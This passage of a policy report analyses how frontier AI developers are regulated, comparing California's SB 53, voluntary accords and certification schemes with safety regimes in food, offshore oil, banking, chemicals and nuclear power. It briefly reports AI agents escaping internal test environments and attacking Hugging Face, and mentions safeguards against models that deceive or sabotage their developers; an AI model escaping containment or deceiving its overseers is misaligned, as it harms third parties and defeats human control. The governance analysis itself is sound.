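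Stronger rules on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles, and each company's total profit rises from 0.375 to 0.4375. Each had been investing too little because the other received half of the return. Neither could trust the other's promise to invest more, but the law makes both promises reliable. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their model, some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation.

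The prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues reviewed mostly cover how people use AI, which suggests that many governments are closer to the weak case than to the strong one, but California and New York place duties on developers. The model assumes strict penalties for any company that misses the minimum, which the American fines do not provide. It also includes only one developer, so it cannot show whether a common standard would make rivals better off by ending a race to release first.

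## Rules that let developers design their own safety measures

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for AI models only if someone can measure how safe a model is, and nobody can yet do that reliably. California and New York instead require developers to write plans for controlling risk, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to doing the same. Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The rules require a firm to write, follow and revise its own plan, but don't prescribe the measures in it. This makes use of what the firm's engineers know, but it also lets the firm write an undemanding plan.

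### Three kinds of rule for one hazard

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work they target. A technology-based rule prescribes a method, a performance-based rule sets a result, and a management-based rule requires planning. Each would deal differently with an AI model capable of serious cyberattacks.

A rule written in February 2026 that prescribed specific safety measures might have required the controls OpenAI chose that month for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, automated monitors that look for suspicious activity, and software that sends risky requests to a weaker model. An inspector could easily check for these controls, but they protect against customers who misuse a released model. The agents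 that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's internal testing. OpenAI deliberately omits or removes such protections there, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The rule would therefore not have prevented the attack.

A rule that sets a required result might forbid a company to release any model that succeeds in more than a fixed share of simulated attacks, and let the company choose the cheapest way to meet that limit. But if a model fails at 300 simulated attacks in a row, its true success rate could still be about 1 percent, and a real attacker can try thousands of times. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist who has co-founded several AI companies, argues that no test can anticipate every task, tool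 and setting. He would treat such tests as a baseline and aim the rules at harm that systems do in real use. That approach suits frequent, moderate harms, because regulators can count them and respond. If the harm is a catastrophic attack, regulators could measure it only after it was too late to prevent.

A rule requiring a plan would make the developer work out how its models could enable or commit cyberattacks, decide on precautions, and take them. Coglianese and Lazer think this kind of rule fits best when regulators cannot easily measure the result and firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one method to suit them all. Chemical safety is an example, because no laboratory test shows that a plant will not explode, and the American workplace safety rule on chemical processes covers more than 25,000 sites.

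Frontier AI also meets both conditions, though for a different reason. The few developers build their models in broadly similar ways, but their methods change within months. A prescribed method could therefore work for any part of the job that stops changing.

### From hazard list to revised plan

American food regulators require a planning system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A meat plant lists what could contaminate its food at each stage and picks the points where it can control each hazard. It sets a limit for each point, records its measurements, and corrects the process when a measurement exceeds the limit.

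A developer of a model with strong hacking skills would go through similar steps, starting by identifying hazards, such as a criminal using the model to write malware or the model breaking out of a test. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) found that several British and EU regulatory systems rely on a similar cycle. They think autonomous agents strain it, because a company cannot control risks it did not foresee. Microsoft funded their study, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

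The developer then sets a threshold, the capability level at which a model needs extra precautions, and chooses controls for models that reach it. OpenAI calls its threshold "High." The developer also documents its test results and decisions. In its system card (a published safety report) for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but was applying the safeguards anyway.

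An inspector can then compare the plan with the company's records and practice. The company revises the plan when it learns something new. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls on agents and further isolating its test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

A regulator can find a breach at several points in this cycle.

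| Breach | What the regulator has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | A required document is missing | The developer never publishes a framework |
| Inadequate plan | The planned measures would not control the hazard | The plan covers misuse by customers but not the company's own tests |
| Departure from the plan | The company did not do what it promised | It releases a "High" model without the promised safeguards |
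| False statement | The company's account does not match the facts | It claims that staff watched every test when nobody did |

Inadequacy is the hardest of these to prove, because officials have to know enough to judge the plan. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant when HACCP began, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government audit which found that the inspectors could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Two large inspection offices expected to take up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

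The Food and Drug Administration had even less capacity. It visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read and could review each one before the company used it, as Canadian regulators do with fish processors' plans. But it would need staff who could judge the quality of a cyber test.

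Whether officials can prove that a company departed from its plan depends on how the plan is worded. Massachusetts tells companies that use toxic chemicals to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives, a phrase an inspector can argue about indefinitely. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents requires written steps for eight situations, including an emergency shutdown, and refresher training at least every three years. An inspector can check compliance by reading the manual and the training log.

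An AI developer might promise "appropriate safeguards" when it tests dangerous models. Or it might promise that no test of hacking ability will run on an internet-connected machine, and that a person will review every alert within 15 minutes. Officials could check these specific commitments by examining the network and the logs. Coglianese and Lazer warn that regulators who demand too much detail lose the flexibility that made planning attractive.

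### When a company would rather not look

A planning rule can also discourage a company from looking for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer model the company's decision in two stages. It first decides whether to plan, which costs C, or risk an expected penalty of P₁ for not planning. Once it has a plan, it learns its payoff from carrying it out, M, which is negative if the measures cost more than they earn. If it does nothing, it faces an expected penalty of P₂. It will carry out the plan only if

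M > −P₂.

Suppose thorough cyber tests cost a developer $1 million and have a 20 percent chance of revealing a weakness that would cost $50 million to fix. The fix would protect people outside the company but earn it nothing. If the regulator always makes the company fix what it finds, testing costs the company an average of $1 million + 0.2 × $50 million, or $11 million. The company will test only if the expected penalty for not testing is higher than that.

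A company therefore has a reason to avoid finding weaknesses if the regulator enforces only fixes, and will test its model but ignore the result if the regulator enforces only tests. If each penalty were $1 million, the company would not test, and even if it did, it would not pay for the fix. A company that has already found the weakness also has reason to leave it out of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hidden hazards, which are also the easiest to conceal from an inspector.

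Sometimes a duty to plan is enough, because companies find measures that save them money. Massachusetts does not require companies to carry out their plans for reducing toxic chemicals, but about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. An AI developer might similarly fix a fault that annoys its customers. It has less reason to pay for a precaution that protects only third parties, so a regulator would have to make it both look for such precautions and adopt them.

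### The record in other industries

The best evidence in favor of planning rules comes from laws like the one in Massachusetts. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that had adopted such laws. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by about 30 percent more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to avoid creating pollution. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because companies had by then made the cheap improvements. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the decline could reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases.

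Rare disasters more closely resemble the worst risks from AI. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

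Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An installation may not operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. No accident on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people, but disasters on that scale were rare before the change too, so this is only weak evidence that safety cases work.

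Between 2004 and 2007, Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations for a program called *Key Programme 3*. It found that many of them had equipment in poor condition, and that senior managers made too little use of the information they had about it. The regulator had to accept a safety case for each installation before it could operate, so accepting a document did not ensure that companies maintained their equipment.

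A safety case can also be worthless from the start. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, which came from fuel leaking near a hot pipe. The people who prepared the document had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe, and treated the work as paperwork. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and a new name, "risk case," to direct attention to what could go wrong. An AI company could make the same mistake in its safety case if its earlier models had caused no serious harm.

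Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how risky its loans were. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold against losses, so banks had a financial reason to underestimate risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined individual German loans. They could compare loans under the new and old rules because banks had moved to the new system one group of loans at a time.

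The study found that banks systematically understated risk in models that supervisors had already approved, especially where the banks gained most from doing so. In a 2014 version of the study, the actual default rate was 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models indicated.

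Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar role in an AI developer's plan, because a low score lets the company avoid the cost of safeguards. Researchers could expose the banks' errors by counting defaults, but an AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophes to check developers' tests against, so it would have to repeat some of the tests itself or pay someone independent to do so.

### How SB 53 makes a company's plan binding

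California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally.

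The law requires the company to review the framework every year and to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

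SB 53 penalizes three of the breaches in the table: a missing plan, a departure from the plan and a materially false statement about it. It exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But it sets no minimum for thresholds or controls, so a weak plan is lawful as long as it addresses every required topic. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring companies to reduce systemic risks, which lets the AI Office object that a company's measures are inadequate.

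When developers are legally bound by safety commitments they write themselves, they have a reason to keep those commitments vague. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test every model's hacking ability for four weeks before release, and another promises to "consider external testing where appropriate." Both then hire one team for three weeks. They took the same precautions, but only the first broke the law. That developer now has a reason to remove the numbers from the next version of its commitments.

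A company can also weaken its framework openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development from its scaling policy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

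SB 53's small fines limit this incentive, and a developer that wants to impress customers or insurers may prefer precise promises. Legislators could also require each framework to state, for every threshold, which test the company will run, which result will trigger safeguards and who will make the decision. The company would still choose the content, but an inspector could check it.

### The first alleged breaches

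The first accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, when the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model rated "High" in any risk area without first putting safeguards in place.

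OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this one did not. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and had relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

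The dispute shows why testable wording matters. If the state had sued, a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by its sentence, and then whether the model had an ability that the company could not measure directly. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule, so a developer can benefit from its own unclear drafting. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

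After the Hugging Face attack in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the attack (TRT Haber, *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, in Turkish). He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

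Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

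The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute instead of SB 53. The choice makes sense given what the state wants. Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides for civil penalties of limited size, and the attack seems to have fallen well short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. A violation of SB 53 could still support the case, because unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. By early December, the state had not announced a penalty under SB 53 against any developer.

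Part of the suit alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and with constant oversight. That gives companies another reason to promise less. But the nuisance claim depends on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, whatever it promised. If that claim succeeds, a vague framework will protect a developer from such claims no better than a precise one.

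### Whether the rules should become more specific

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators first require developers to follow high-level principles, then replace these with precise rules as they learn. It also calls for regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers follow the principles, and for urgent work to build up regulators' capacity. The argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

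The meat inspectors lacked the knowledge to judge plans, which casts some doubt on the last assumption. California has adopted only part of the advice. It lets developers choose their own measures but has not assigned any agency to decide whether those measures are good enough. Without such an agency, officials will learn little from the early frameworks about how to write better rules.

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that rules should stay flexible because AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They compare management-based rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but needs an attentive person at the other end. On this view, a precise rule about test environments might prevent a repeat of the July attack, but the next accident would probably happen in some other way.

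This is a good argument against replacing plans with precise rules, but regulators could still add a few. The Department of Agriculture combined its planning rule with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in meat. An AI regulator could similarly keep the general duty to plan and also require companies to test models' hacking ability only on isolated networks. Regulators have learned enough from the July attack to write that rule, but they may not know for years how to set a limit on a model's ability to deceive its developers.

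In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before major training runs, which would cover the testing phase in which the July attack happened. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several ways to argue that an AI system is safe, the simplest being that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Before training, however, a company can only predict a model's abilities, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous ones can arise unexpectedly. The safety case would therefore have to depend largely on how the company would contain the model, how often it would test it during training, and which results would make it stop. Britain's offshore regulator can prevent a platform from operating by refusing to accept its safety case. If an AI developer only had to write a safety case, without needing approval, the company that wanted to start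 training would also decide whether its argument was good enough.

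## Voluntary commitments, industry self-policing and rewards for joining

In September 2026, six technology companies promised President Trump that they would control and audit their most capable AI models. Their agreement sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. American chemical companies and nuclear operators began policing themselves in a similar way after disasters in their industries. The chemical companies' program seems to have done little to reduce pollution. The nuclear program has a better reputation, but it operated alongside a federal agency that could shut down a plant. Some scholars would instead reward AI developers for accepting outside checks.

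### What can hold a company to a promise

Breaking a promise can hurt a company even if no law enforces the promise. Customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, and an insurer may raise its premium or refuse cover. Rival companies may also put pressure on a careless one, because the public often blames a whole industry for one company's accident. Companies across the industry may also fear that legislators will respond with a stricter law, the same background threat that leads them to negotiate standards.

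These pressures depend on outsiders being able to tell whether the company kept its promise, and a skipped safety test may leave no public trace.

An industry-wide promise can also hide which companies keep it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how membership of a program can become a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful. Companies with poor records then have the most reason to join. If one of them has an accident, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

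Other scholars think an industry can control its members without formal penalties. Executives may be ashamed to lag behind their peers, staff may come to share new values, and companies may teach one another cheaper ways to be safe. The chemical industry's program relied on all three.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

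The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies were to reduce pollution continually, but each decided by how much. Each year, the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

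King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the program. After the program began, members improved more slowly than other companies.

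That second result is less certain than the first, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while doing no better than companies outside the program.

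Companies also chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. If the companies that struggled most to cut pollution joined to get help, the program would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a company would join partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, strict rules in New Jersey might make joining cheaper for a company, but would not directly change what its Louisiana plant emitted.

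They found no reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants compared with similar plants outside the program. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. Still, two studies with different methods failed to find the benefit the industry claimed. Both mostly cover the years before 2002, during which the program had no outside certification.

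King and Lenox suggest that the program's purpose was part of the problem. Chemical companies had worked together to protect their shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution. After an incident, an association of AI developers would also be able to choose between changing public opinion and improving safety.

### Nuclear operators and the Peach Bottom shutdown

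American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant, report to its chief executive and rate it on a scale where 5 is worst. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

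The nuclear industry had several advantages over the chemical industry in policing itself. It had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless rival. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," also conducted its own inspections and could close a plant.

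The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO could do with and without the NRC's help. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter, which the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of declining performance at Peach Bottom and told the company's top two executives. A year later they gave the plant the worst rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low," then wrote again because managers had responded so defensively.

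The utility's insurer could also have known. As a condition of cover, it required the company to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation, and the company agreed in November 1984. The NRC also criticized the plant's management in a June 1986 report. By October 1986, the plant had improved only enough for INPO to raise its rating from 5 to 4.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. The NRC no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The company had hired engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional, and these engineers reported the operators to the NRC after managers failed to act. Witnesses later told the company's investigators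 that operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room.

INPO had warned the company for 27 months, but the company had not corrected these problems. Peer pressure and an insurer's access to bad ratings were evidently not enough to make it do so, and neither had revealed that the operators were asleep.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that its recovery plan left the underlying management problems in place. In a letter the following January, he called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the nation, held senior management responsible, and asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter on January 29 and resigned as president on February 3, according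 to the campaign group TMIA (2019).

This is a single case, remembered because self-policing failed. Plants that quietly fixed what INPO criticized left no comparable public record. Still, the sequence of events suggests that INPO's engineers were better at diagnosing a badly run company than at making it change, while the NRC could stop the company but needed help judging its management.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to audit themselves. Sites were more likely to keep this promise when regulators often inspected them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation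 cannot replace traditional enforcement.

This result complicates the idea of bargaining under threat. A threat may persuade a reluctant company to sign, but the company may then do as little as it can. However, companies that volunteer without a threat may already be more conscientious. The finding about inspections is easier to apply, because a regulator controls how often it inspects but not whether a company volunteers sincerely.

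### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them the next year. The commitments included having their models tested before release, protecting model weights, and sharing information about risks. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

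OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, but the average was only a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. The researchers could count only what the companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights well without saying so. But the public could not tell such a company from one that had done nothing, and Responsible Care seems to have failed under the same condition.

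A developer may fail to meet even a commitment that specifies a number. OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on long-term safety. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), the team received only 1 to 2 percent. An outsider could not have checked the share without access to OpenAI's internal records.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

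There is a reasonable argument for this change. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later from less careful companies. Keeping a pledge that the company's managers no longer intend to honor would also mislead the public. But the pledge was meant to bind the company even when stopping would hurt its business, and stopping hurts most when rivals are close. Under the new condition, the pledge is weakest during a close race, just when developers are under the most pressure to skip precautions.

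The threat of reputational damage was not enough to prevent the change. Anthropic presumably expected some criticism and preferred it to the risk of having to stop while its competitors continued.

Mark proposes binding all the developers at once through a supervised self-regulatory organization, like the one American stockbrokers must join. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The organization could require expert testing before a release, and industry fees would let it match the developers' salaries. Mark accepts that developers might capture such a body, but thinks they already have great influence through private lobbying. The proposal resembles INPO with compulsory membership, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that the government agency would need the power to stop a member that ignored the organization's findings.

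### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety accord on "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

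On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names its four leaders, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

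Members of this task force met the six companies on December 3 and set dates for parts of the Accord, according to CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Date set on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
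| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and receive their reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because a journalist can ask on January 1 whether each company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditors are competent. The companies are due to hire them a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standard to apply. The task force's report is due one day after the last of these deadlines, too soon to show whether the controls work.

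Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Arbel notes that the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) treats regulation mainly as an obstacle in a technological race with China. On this view, a law would slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones. The Accord presents safety as each company's own responsibility and as a way to earn the public's trust. It also has the advantage of speed, since the companies agreed to have all four layers in place about four months after signing, while a federal law may take years.

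Critics can point out that the Biden administration tried voluntary commitments in 2023, and that by September 2026 three of the Accord's signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. The Accord's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom also went to people inside the company, who did not correct the problems. A month before signing the Accord, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, which suggests that it did not think voluntary measures were enough.

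The Accord covers few companies, and its signatories have little power over one another. Crowell & Moring say it is unclear whether the many businesses that deploy frontier models will adopt it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to do. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. If the six signatories agreed to punish a member that broke the Accord, they could expect a similar lawsuit. King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason the chemical industry's association had little control over its members.

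The promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the task force's leaders, can bring a case against a company that deceives the public. If a developer announced that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the commission could treat the announcement as deceptive. A developer that hired a lenient auditor, and truthfully said it had hired an auditor, would face much less legal risk.

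### Certification in return for legal protection

A government can also reward companies for accepting checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers would choose whether to join and which body to use. The body they chose would audit them at least once a year, and a government commission would audit the private bodies.

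In exchange, victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer, or harm from its own use of a model, such as one that escapes from a test and attacks somebody. A certified developer would therefore still be liable for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

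Protection from lawsuits attracts developers only if they expect those lawsuits to cost more than certification. Suppose certification, including the extra precautions it requires, costs a developer $25 million a year and protects it from claims over customers' misuse. If the developer expected those claims to cost an average of $60 million a year, it would join. If courts seldom held developers liable and it expected to pay only $10 million a year, it would stay out. A legislature that wants to attract developers this way therefore needs them to face a serious risk of liability without a certificate.

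The protection also removes the financial incentive that liability gives a developer to prevent misuse, so safety depends heavily on the certifier. Ball thinks this is a good trade because lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the rules one accident at a time, and only about half of the money defendants pay reaches the victims. He adds that American law does not hold a telephone company liable when a customer uses its lines for fraud. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a telephone company can do little to block fraudulent calls.

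California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, had a similar design. The original bill would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defense. In October 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring note. Validation can show developers which auditors the state trusts, but unlike the legal defense in the original bill, it does not by itself give a reluctant developer a reason to hire one.

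Ball took much of his design from a proposal for regulatory markets by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government licenses competing private regulators, and every covered company must choose one. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that such markets would bring private investment and invention to the problem of regulating AI. Compulsory membership removes the need for a reward for joining and prevents the most careless developer from staying out, but developers can still look for the most lenient regulator.

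### Whether competing certifiers would lower standards

Ball expects lenient certifiers to tempt developers, so he proposes to make choosing one risky. If a certifier negligently ignores violations, the government can revoke its license, and every developer it certified then loses its legal protection. A developer would therefore have reason to avoid a certifier that is careless with its other clients.

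Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $20 million a year, and the legal protection is worth $60 million a year. If the developer would lose one year of protection after a revocation, it will avoid the lenient certifier only if it thinks the chance of revocation in a given year is above one in three. If regaining the protection would take three years, a chance above one in nine is enough.

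The government may find this threat hard to carry out. If three of the largest developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the government to reserve it for serious misconduct. A certifier that was only somewhat too lenient could probably keep its license and attract more clients.

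Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modeled a market of private regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They used evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. Their main finding is that the result depends on how the government pays the regulators. They warn that the obvious scheme, a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches, can easily fail.

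Suppose, for example, that a thorough audit costs a private regulator $2 million more than a superficial one, and the government pays a bounty of $10 million for catching a violation. If thorough audits deter every client from committing violations, the regulator spends the extra $2 million and earns no bounty. It then goes back to superficial audits, and its clients become careless again once they notice.

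Bova and colleagues recommend that the government instead pay each regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. They call this a vigilant incentive. In the example, the private regulator would receive $10 million a year even if all its clients behaved well. If it did superficial audits and its clients became careless, it would lose that payment whenever the government found out. Thorough audits are worth the extra $2 million they cost if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent.

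Competing certifiers would therefore not inevitably lower standards, but the government would need to find out what they had missed. In the example, it would have to discover at least one in five failures, either by testing some models itself or by investigating incidents well enough to know what a competent auditor would have noticed. A private market could spare the government from examining every model, but the government would still need its own experts. The underlying model is theoretical, and strategies that spread gradually through a large population may spread differently among a handful of developers.

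### Subsidies and public honors

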